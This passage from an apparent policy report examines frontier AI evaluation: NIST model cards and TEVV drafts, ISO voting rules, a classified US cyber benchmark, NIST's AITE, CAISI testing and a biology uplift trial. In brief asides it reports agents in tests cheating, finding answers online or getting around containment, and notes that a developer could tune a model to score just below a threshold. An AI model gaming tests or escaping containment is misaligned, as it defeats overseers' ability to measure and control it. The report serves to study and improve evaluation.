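| Analyses | Performance overall and for separate categories | Optional |
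| Performance limitations | Weaknesses that users might not expect | Recommended if tests revealed any |
| Metrics and results | Scores, particularly on established benchmarks | Recommended |
| Intended use evaluated | The task that each group of results concerns | Required if the card reports several tasks separately |
| Robustness | Performance under attack or on unfamiliar data | Optional |
| Reliability of the results | Stability, reproducibility and confidence intervals | Optional |
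| Risk and impact analyses | Known vulnerabilities, harms and remaining risks | Recommended if the public record links harm to this or similar models |

A developer can therefore publish a conforming card with no test results, or with scores but no error margins. Using the card is voluntary, and only developers that claim to conform to the document must fill in the required fields.

The card also has no separate field for the harness, token budget, number of attempts, elicitation or safeguards. A developer could describe them under "methodology", but the form doesn't prompt it to. A complete card for GPT-6 Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score, 62.7%, would state that the score came from a single run on unpublished games, using the Standard harness and "max" reasoning effort.

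Amironesei and Dunietz do let anyone add such fields by writing a "profile", which adapts the card to a particular use. A profile can also make optional fields compulsory, but it can't remove the basic requirements. CAISI or the International Network could write a profile for frontier models that required the settings above and a confidence interval. This would probably be the easiest improvement to make, because it wouldn't need a new standard.

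The draft's definition of a model is a bigger obstacle. It covers only the architecture and parameters, leaving out the filters that block dangerous answers and the harness that runs an agent. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the center's argument that many of AI's most serious risks come from how these parts interact. The center had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems and wanted NIST to commit to future work on them. Amironesei and Dunietz say they left whole systems to future work because documentation practices there are less mature. Their caution is reasonable for a universal template, but a frontier test always measures a model inside some system, so a card that describes only the model can't explain the score.

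### TEVV-Athlon, and the wish for one comparable test

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 (NIST AI 200-2) covers the same subject but is not a zero draft. It describes a method for building an assessment around one organisation's needs. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate".

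As NIST explains it, the organisation puts the AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The draft includes one assessment that NIST constructed to illustrate the method. The benefits agency could use the same four stages:

1. It states its objective, which is to clear its backlog of software faults without causing wrong payments.
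2. It decides what to measure and how. The blocks might be correct repairs, new errors and programmers' time. The events might be a run on 200 old faults and a month of supervised use, with a transcript scanner and a staff survey as tools.
3. It runs the events and collects the data.
4. It asks what the results support. Perhaps the agent repaired 78% of the old faults, but checking its work took the programmers nearly as long as making the repairs themselves.

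A benchmark score alone would have missed the last problem. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves of the flexibility because, in his experience, organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. NIST's draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. Marks expects auditors and executives to press for standardisation anyway, which he thinks would remove much of the framework's value.

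ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) likewise contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". But customised tests make comparison difficult. If a tax office builds its own assessment and reports that another agent repaired 85% of its faults, nobody can tell whether that agent is better than the benefits agency's. Suppliers would also have to take a new test for every customer. And a developer that builds its own assessment of its model chooses the objectives, so it can leave out one on which the model would do badly.

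NIST is pursuing both common and custom tests. Less than two weeks before it released the TEVV-Athlon draft, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a NIST programme will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. A buyer can use a common test to narrow the field and a custom one to make the final choice. The common test matters more for judging dangerous capabilities, because a regulator needs to know whether this year's model is more capable than last year's and whether one company's model is riskier than another's.

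### How SC 42 turns a proposal into a standard

NIST will send each finished zero draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI has to agree to propose the draft as a new project, and then SC 42 has to accept it.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rules ISO and IEC share, a committee's participating members are the countries that have signed up to work on it. Abstentions don't count in the votes below.

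| Stage | What happens | Threshold | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee votes on whether to start the project | Two-thirds of participating members that vote; in a large committee, five must also offer experts | 12-week ballot |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | No national vote | Depends on the project plan |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments and the experts revise the text | Consensus; two-thirds may suffice if consensus is in doubt | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
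| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote on the draft international standard | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot |
| Final draft | A last yes-or-no vote, which the committee can skip if the enquiry succeeded without need for technical changes | Same as for the enquiry | 8-week ballot |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | None | A few weeks |

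If only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is the harder condition to meet at the enquiry stage. Suppose 23 countries vote in favour and 9 against. The draft has 72% support, more than the required two-thirds, but it fails because 28% of the votes are negative and the limit is one-quarter. If two of the nine opponents abstain, 7 of 30 votes are negative, or 23%, and the draft passes. The drafters therefore have a strong reason to soften a clause that a handful of countries dislike, even when most countries want to keep it.

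A mature draft can let a committee shorten or skip the working-draft stage, where NIST could save the most time. The draft would still have to go through the ballots and rounds of comments. Even if NIST submitted the TEVV draft in early 2027, a project of two to three years would finish in 2029 or 2030.

Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee" of people from companies, universities, government and other interested organisations. Suppose a committee draft says that evaluators "shall" report the token budget. On the American committee, a developer may want "should", which would make this advice, while a testing company may want to keep "shall". The committee sends SC 42 its agreed comments and a single American vote, or may abstain if its members can't agree. SC 42 doesn't count how many American organisations took each side, so a company that wants a clause removed can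 try to persuade mirror committees in several countries where it has offices, whereas a small nonprofit usually has the staff for one committee at most.

SC 42 already has several projects on testing. NIST contributes to the 42119 series on AI testing, which SC 42 is writing jointly with ISO and IEC's software-testing experts. Two parts of the series cover red-teaming. Other projects cover the reliability of AI systems, metrics for language tasks, and performance metrics for classification and similar tasks. The TEVV standard would provide a general framework for using these documents. Judging by their titles, none of the projects on NIST's list is a protocol for measuring a frontier model's dangerous capabilities.

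### Is frontier evaluation ready for a standard?

NIST has taken different positions on whether AI evaluation is ready for standardisation. In its March 2026 presentation, it lists terminology and "TEVV methods/metrics" as urgently needed and ready for standardisation, but says test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard) need more scientific work first. In its July 2025 outline, however, NIST wrote that the field was moving too fast for a specific or technical standard. Both positions can be right because the presentation covers all kinds of AI, and some evaluation methods, such as counting a medical classifier's errors, are mature, while others, such as estimating how much an agent could help a hacker, are not.

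Researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) give reasons for waiting. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more with each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, doubted that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

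Token budgets are an example of what can go wrong if a standard is set too early. A committee that saw the results of the International Network's third joint test in 2025 could reasonably have fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI's experiments with newer models soon showed that this was far too low. A standard with the old limit would have made dangerous models look safer, and developers could have cited it in their defence. Correcting it could have taken years, because ISO can go up to five years between reviews of a standard and a revision takes more time.

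Governments will keep making decisions while the science matures. NIST's stakeholders worry that rules will fragment if standards arrive late, and a developer may already face different terms from NIST, the International Network and the EU. NPR also found that outside evaluators, who work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. A standard on independence, access and publication would help with these problems, even if nobody yet agreed on the best test of hacking skill.

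The dispute is easier to settle one kind of rule at a time. A rule that evaluators must state their token limit stays useful even after a specific limit, such as 2.5 million tokens, goes out of date. The same is true of rules that they must state the harness, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the formula for the error margin. Common terms and reporting rules therefore look ready for a formal standard now, but it seems too early for pass marks, compulsory benchmarks and fixed levels of elicitation.

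ISO and IEC have a suitable format for subjects between the two, the technical specification, which is meant for work that is still developing. It needs only a two-thirds vote of the participating members and comes up for review after three years. SC 42 could use one for elicitation, to record what experienced evaluators do without presenting it as settled science.

The outline is more cautious than it needs to be. Dozens of countries can accept a general framework, but a developer could follow it faithfully, with clear objectives and good records, and still spend too little effort on elicitation. Requiring a few specific items in the evaluation report would at least let readers notice the lack of effort.

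### How voluntary text gains force

A purchase contract can make a voluntary standard binding on one supplier. If the benefits agency's contract requires a conforming model card, the supplier has to fill in every field the standard requires. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 encourages this by directing US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, instead of standards the government writes for itself. Federal buyers would therefore have more reason to use a zero draft that passes through SC 42 than the same text issued as a NIST guideline.

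Audit laws, by contrast, create demand for criteria whether or not they are ready, because an audit compares what a company did with written criteria. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. On the timetable above, the first audits will take place a year or more before SC 42 could publish a TEVV standard.

Auditors will then have to rely on other documents. If they check only whether a developer followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily. They could instead use NIST AI 800-2, the International Network's guide or Appendix 3 of the EU Code. None of these is an Illinois rule, but a developer that ignored all three would have to explain why. If most auditors settle on the same document, it will become the working standard without any vote. Demand for audits may also extend beyond Illinois, since NPR reports that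 six companies promised in a White House document in September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

The generality of the TEVV outline and TEVV-Athlon is a problem for audits. An auditor can easily confirm that a company stated its objectives, assigned responsibilities and kept records, but will find it much harder to confirm that the company's tests would have found a dangerous ability. A framework without specific methods gives the auditor little basis for objecting that a test would have missed one. Marks's worry about completed assessments that miss the real risk applies even more strongly to an annual audit, because the company pays for a result it can show to others.

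When lawmakers refer to a standard, they have to decide which edition applies. A law that names a particular edition keeps requiring the old methods after evaluators have found better ones. If the law refers to the latest edition instead, a committee of national bodies can change a developer's legal duties without another vote in the legislature. NIST's drafts are free, but ISO usually sells its standards, so a small evaluator, or an Illinois resident who wanted to check what an audit had covered, might have to buy the text first.

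## Tests whose content is withheld

Some of the criteria that the US government began to apply to frontier models in 2026 are not available to the public, whereas anyone can buy and read an ISO standard.

Keeping a test's questions from developers limits contamination, but if outsiders can't see what the test measures or which score counts as dangerous, they can't tell whether the evaluator made a mistake. The cyber assessment under Executive Order 14409 keeps both the questions and these criteria secret. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, hides its test data but publishes its tasks and metrics.

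### What the executive order sets up

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave three departments 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through CISA. They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, which acts through the director of NIST. The order's first draft did not mention NIST's director in this provision, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

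The order describes the following process:

1. The departments build the benchmarks and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that description.
3. The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
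4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer together select those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may get it later. Thirty days is about 21 working days, and the EU Code suggests at least 20 for most evaluations. But the American figure is a maximum, so the agencies could easily get less time than the Code suggests.

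The order is unclear about the NSA director's role. The sentence that assigns "such a determination" to the director follows one about determining the threshold, so read literally, it means the director sets the threshold. Most commentators take the sentence to mean that the director decides whether each model crosses the threshold.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, and developers do not have to hand anything over, but they can't opt out of being assessed. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA has to build its benchmarks whether or not developers cooperate, and that it may not tell a developer the result. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

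### What has come out since August

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" unclassified documents to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

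The White House went through the text with selected companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several agencies take part in the government's review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The administration encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form rather than early versions.

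The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap for a test of hacking ability, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after finding that it is dangerous. CAISI can still test such models after release. NIST lists a preliminary assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model.

Axios reported in September that companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they have to rely largely on memory. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), some in the industry fear that companies outside the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. Critics warn that a private rulebook may give the companies inside the process a head start (Nolan, 2026).

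Later in August, the NSA's deputy director would not say whether early access had begun, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra and called the review "productive". His comment is a participant's opinion of a process that nobody else can examine. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

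The most detailed evidence comes from a freedom of information lawsuit. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the nonprofit sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis. On 30 October, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

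The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework, dated 31 July, is seven pages long, too short for detailed test protocols, which are presumably in the classified benchmarks. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so the government seems to have been approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

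The government cites national security among its grounds for withholding the framework. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the text was unclassified, although part of it may be classified or the government may have classified it later. The government also cites protections for internal deliberation and legal advice, which seem odd grounds for withholding a final document that it showed to companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

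### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In AITE, data providers supply a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST keeps the data "sequestered" in an isolated environment where developers can't see them. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tasks in which a model receives text and images and writes an answer.

| Task | Purpose | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
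| Quantum dot control | Help to tune tiny devices that confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genome variant curation | Help experts to check variations in human DNA for reference datasets | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | Recognise emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The average error rate is simple to interpret, and mean squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones. A detection cost function combines two kinds of error, missed events and false alarms, and weights them by how much they matter. In its usual form, it is:

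cost = M × (miss rate) × p + F × (false-alarm rate) × (1 − p)

Here M is the cost of a miss, F is the cost of a false alarm, and p is the share of images that show a real event. In an illustrative example that does not come from NIST, 1% of images show an emergency and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. Model A misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 2% of the other images, while Model B misses 2% and raises false alarms on 10%. With F set at 1, A's cost is 0.07 and B's is 0.11, so A is better. If a miss costs 200 times as much, A's cost rises to 0.22 and B's to 0.14, so B is better.

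The ranking therefore depends on a weight the evaluator chooses. NIST names its metrics and publishes a test plan for each task, so a fire chief who thinks missed emergencies should count for more can object without seeing the images. The NSA's benchmarks must involve similar choices, but outsiders can't dispute them.

Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the evaluation plan can take part. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is sensitive but not secret. NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it, so a developer can't take the test privately and publish the score only if it is good.

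The programme has hardly any results so far. According to the road map in NIST (2026), it started with results from a single model, which the overview identifies only as "Example Model 1", an open model from autumn 2025. NIST plans a leaderboard that will show uncertainty as well as scores, and eventually hundreds of tests. For now, it warns that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks.

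Kelley described AITE as focused on safety, but none of the three tasks tests for a dangerous ability. The tasks are more useful to a laboratory or an emergency service choosing a model. Frontier developers may be reluctant to take part if NIST needs a copy of the model, since they guard their weights closely. If NIST instead sent the questions to a developer's servers, the data would be less secure, as with ARC Prize's "semi-private" games.

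### Secret questions and secret criteria

| | Cyber assessment under the order | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Classified | Hidden from developers |
| What the test measures | "Advanced cyber capabilities", with no public detail | Three tasks, each with a public test plan |
| Scoring method | Classified | Public metric for each task |
| Threshold | Not public | None, because AITE has no pass mark |
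| Participants | Under no duty to say that they took part | Named with their results |
| Results | No duty to publish | Published for every submitted model |

Preventing contamination requires keeping only the test items secret. Scale AI also withholds from developers the data in DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it made with NIST's frontier AI centre. But the company disclosed the subjects the questions cover and tested about 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive said that people could trust the results because the data were held out.

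When the criteria are secret too, even a simple announcement is hard to interpret. Suppose the government said that a new model was not a covered frontier model. The model might lack the skill to carry out serious attacks, or the testers might have allowed it too few tokens, left its safeguards on, or counted refusals as failures. The agencies might also have raised the threshold, in which case the new model could be more dangerous than one they had designated earlier. Readers couldn't tell which explanation was right, and other laboratories couldn't try to reproduce the result.

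The US government has good reasons to classify much of a cyber test. A list of the tasks would show foreign governments and criminals which kinds of attack the US can recognise, and might reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train or prompt its model to score just below it.

These arguments apply to the tasks and probably to the precise threshold, but they are weaker for the rest of the protocol. UK AISI has published cyber results at different token budgets, which probably gave attackers little they could use. The agencies could likewise state how many tasks and attempts they use, what token budget they allow, whether safeguards are off, and how they treat results close to the threshold. They could also publish the rules for joining the review, since a developer has to know what it is volunteering for.

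Secrecy carries its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

### One office as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists made the main published proposal for reform in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts able to catch errors. The order gives Treasury and Homeland Security a share in building the benchmarks, so the director may not control the standard alone. The criticism still has force because the NSA takes part in both steps, while the other agencies are only consulted on the final decision.

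The NSA also wants to use the models itself. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", and ExecutiveGov reports that it is trying to acquire and use new systems faster. This doesn't necessarily bias its measurements, but it is another reason for someone else to check them.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and relevant staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use. The Federation accepts that this would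 take extra time and money but considers both manageable.

This plan would allow outside experts to check the tests without publishing them. For example, an assessor could rerun part of a benchmark and report that the NSA had mistaken refusals for inability. The centres would be independent of the companies, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be better placed to criticise the NSA.

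The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. At present, a water company can't find out whether it qualifies for early access to a model that could help it find flaws in its systems. The government withheld the partners' names because it derived them from developers' confidential customer lists, which may justify hiding the names but is no reason to hide the criteria. Using customer lists also makes public criteria more important, because an organisation that isn't already a customer may never be considered.

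Foreign evaluators could provide another check, but the White House has limited their access too. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. UK AISI's director confirmed that it had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Astra before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing with foreign governments among the issues that the unpublished framework leaves unresolved. If UK AISI gets a model only after the American review, it can't alert the American testers to a mistake in time to affect their decision.

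Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This goes further than the order, which gives the government no power to block a release. Companies may still find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives developers a strong incentive to cooperate.

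### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's testing began before the order and is based on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, giving the centre access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. Developers supply some models with reduced safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what they can do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

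The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024 to bring in specialists from other parts of the government, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. A measurement institute has few experts on nuclear weapons or military networks, and a defence agency may know little about prompts and harnesses, so each can correct the other's mistakes.

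The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI's published assessments include those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Chinese models that it could test without the developer's permission. As a result, outsiders can read more about CAISI's tests of foreign models than about its tests of unreleased American ones.

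Even that source of information seems to be gone. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. The centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence.

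The centre still publishes guidance, and its private tests contribute to it. The October practices on agent incidents draw on its secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These tests can show drafters where testing goes wrong, such as when an agent finds the answer online or gets around a containment measure. A guideline can describe the problem and recommend a precaution without naming the model or company.

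Much of the underlying evidence has to remain private. Releasing transcripts carries the usual risks, scores for an unreleased model would expose a company's plans, and a working method of bypassing safeguards would be dangerous until the flaw was fixed. Readers of the guidance therefore often have to take CAISI's word that a problem is common or that a precaution works.

CAISI could reduce this problem by reproducing some of its findings on open models, which anyone can download. For example, if private tests suggested that agents cheat less when the prompt states the rules, the centre could run the same comparison on an open model and publish the prompts, settings and results. This wouldn't work for a weakness that only one unreleased model has, but much of the guidance concerns faults in the tests, and CAISI can demonstrate many of those without revealing anything about a developer's next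 product.

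## Measuring how much a model helps people

In the benefits agency's test, model A correctly repaired 78% of the old software faults. The agency still doesn't know how much the model would help its programmers. They might already repair 85% of such faults on their own. They might also describe a fault too vaguely for the model to find it, or accept a wrong repair because it looks convincing.

An uplift study is meant to measure how much a model helps people. The agency could recruit 60 programmers and randomly give 30 of them the model. Both groups would work on the same faults for a week, and the agency would record in advance that the outcome is the share of faults repaired correctly. If the programmers with the model repair 88% and the others 85%, the uplift is 3 percentage points.

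Without the comparison group, the agency might credit the model with the whole 88%. If programmers could choose their group, the most skilled might all choose the model, and the agency would mistake their skill for the model's effect. If the agency chose the outcome afterwards, it could try speed, code quality and staff satisfaction until one favoured the model.

Evaluators use the same design to study how dangerous a model is, for example by checking whether novices with a model get further in a laboratory than novices with a search engine. "Uplift" can therefore mean higher productivity or greater ability to do harm. NIST says its research with OpenMined, which makes software for evaluations on private data, will inform voluntary standards for measuring effects such as "workforce or productivity uplift".

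### The November draft

NIST's centre for frontier AI, CAISSI, released SP 2400-801, an initial public draft on uplift studies, on 24 November 2026. NIST is taking comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027, compared with 60 days for the draft on automated benchmarks.

SP 2400-801 is a first draft and may change considerably before NIST finishes it. No one seems to have published a response as of early December. It is harder to review than AI 800-2 because an uplift study involves both the usual difficulties of testing a model and those of running an experiment on people. A large 2025 trial had most of these difficulties.

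### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. From late June to late August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools for them, including AI summaries in search results.

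An independent statistician assigned people to the groups using the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers. The team had registered in advance which of the beacon's numbers it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient split. The participants knew whether they had a model. To keep this from affecting the scoring, two couriers collected and shuffled everyone's samples, and the staff who assessed them didn't know which group each came from.

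The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

| Outcome | Result | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% with a model, 6.6% without | Primary, registered in advance |
| Cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% with, 55.3% without (P = 0.059) | Secondary |
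| Cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% with, 62.5% without (P = 0.025) | Secondary |
| Success on a "typical" task | 1.42 times as likely with a model (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Designed after the results were in |
| Progress through 22 steps | Group with models ahead at 21 | Exploratory |

Readers cannot conclude from the first row that the models were useless, or from the last row that they helped at nearly every stage.

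### Nine successes

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to models more than doubling them.

The researchers had expected far more successes. They planned for rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also too high. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (roughly an increase from 6.6% to 12.4%).

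Each group would have needed about 430 people to give the trial a 90% chance of detecting that increase, according to a standard formula. At this trial's attendance rate, participants would have spent about 127,000 hours in the laboratory instead of 23,000.

Easy tasks cause a different problem. More than half of the internet group passed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. When 55% of people succeed without a model, even a perfect model can't multiply that rate by more than about 1.8. The most informative tasks are therefore moderately difficult for the comparison group, and evaluators can find them only by testing tasks on similar people first. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests, but they now think larger ones may be necessary.

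A guideline could ask evaluators to publish the success rates they assumed, where they got them, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. Readers would then be less likely to mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference".

### Which outcome counts

Completing all three tasks is a strict outcome. It is close to what a security official cares about, since a person who gets halfway hasn't made anything, but it leaves out most of what happened in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues therefore also counted how many people reached each of 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at every step but one.

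The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. A handful of people who start quickly can therefore put their group ahead at several steps in a row. Starting quickly may not mean much either, since people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group.

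Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, similar to the mixed models in NIST AI 800-3, that uses the results of each task to help estimate the others. This analysis produced the figure of 1.42 for a typical task. It also gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, although the raw success rate was slightly lower for people who used an AI model. The two results can differ because the raw comparison rests on nine people, while the statistical model also uses the many successes on single tasks.

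But pooling works best if models help by a similar amount on every task, and they may not have done so in this trial. Participants got usable instructions for cell culture, but the models often gave them wrong information on another core task. The researchers also designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished. They acknowledge that it is post hoc, and other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates. Still, the pooled result is more useful for planning the next trial than for drawing conclusions now.

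A ratio for one task doesn't show how much a model helps with a whole project. If a project had three independent tasks and a model made success on each 1.4 times as likely, success on all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. In practice the tasks aren't independent, because the same person does them all. Participants in this trial also worked on separate tasks rather than completing a project from beginning to end.

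The cell culture results depend on whom the researchers count. The advantage of the group with models just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P < 0.05) among all 153 participants, but meets it among the 128 who completed the programme. Leaving out the other 25 is risky, because people don't drop out at random. If weak participants get discouraged using a model and leave, those who remain will make it look better than it is. Here, similar numbers left each group (13 and 12), but they may have left for different reasons.

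The trial also used one-sided tests, which can detect only whether the models helped. A two-sided test, which can also detect whether they hindered, would roughly double the cell culture P values. The researchers also tested four tasks separately. With four independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 19%.

Researchers can't always keep to their plan. On the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the rule for moving past the first task because few people were passing it. They changed the pass mark for another task after the sessions had ended, and registered the detailed statistical plan only after the trial had started. These changes are less worrying because the analysts still didn't know which participants had used a model, so they couldn't have chosen a rule that favoured one group. Drafters could allow changes as long as the analysts don't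 yet know who used a model, and require evaluators to list each change with its date.

### How well participants use the model

Participants in an uplift study have to elicit the model's capabilities themselves, whereas the evaluator does this in a benchmark test. Some participants made little effort. Over the eight weeks, individual use of the models ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown the model what had gone wrong. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI models before the groups were drawn.

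The trial therefore measured the effect of offering ordinary novices a model. That effect is the right thing to measure for a company deciding whether to buy licences for its staff, but it is less suitable for judging the threat from a determined person, who would presumably keep working at the prompts. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

The researchers found no sign that heavier users did better on the cell culture task, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak, because the interval for the comparison runs from an odds ratio of 0.71 to 2.73, which includes a strong benefit. The researchers also didn't assign participants to heavy or light use, so people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking.

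A third group with several weeks of coaching would answer the question. If it did much better than the group with the short course, the limit would be people's skill at using the model. If it didn't, the limit would more likely be the model itself, or manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that manual skills were the limit. But a third group would require about 50% more participants, and this trial already had too few.

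Blocking AI tools in the internet-only comparison group worked fairly well here, since only 4 of its 76 participants admitted to using any, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. But AI answers are now part of ordinary web search, so fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI. A regulator deciding about a new model may be more interested in what it adds to last year's models, and would want a comparison group that can use those. That difference is probably smaller, so detecting it would take even more participants.

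### Models that change during the trial

Hong and colleagues added new models during the trial. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended.

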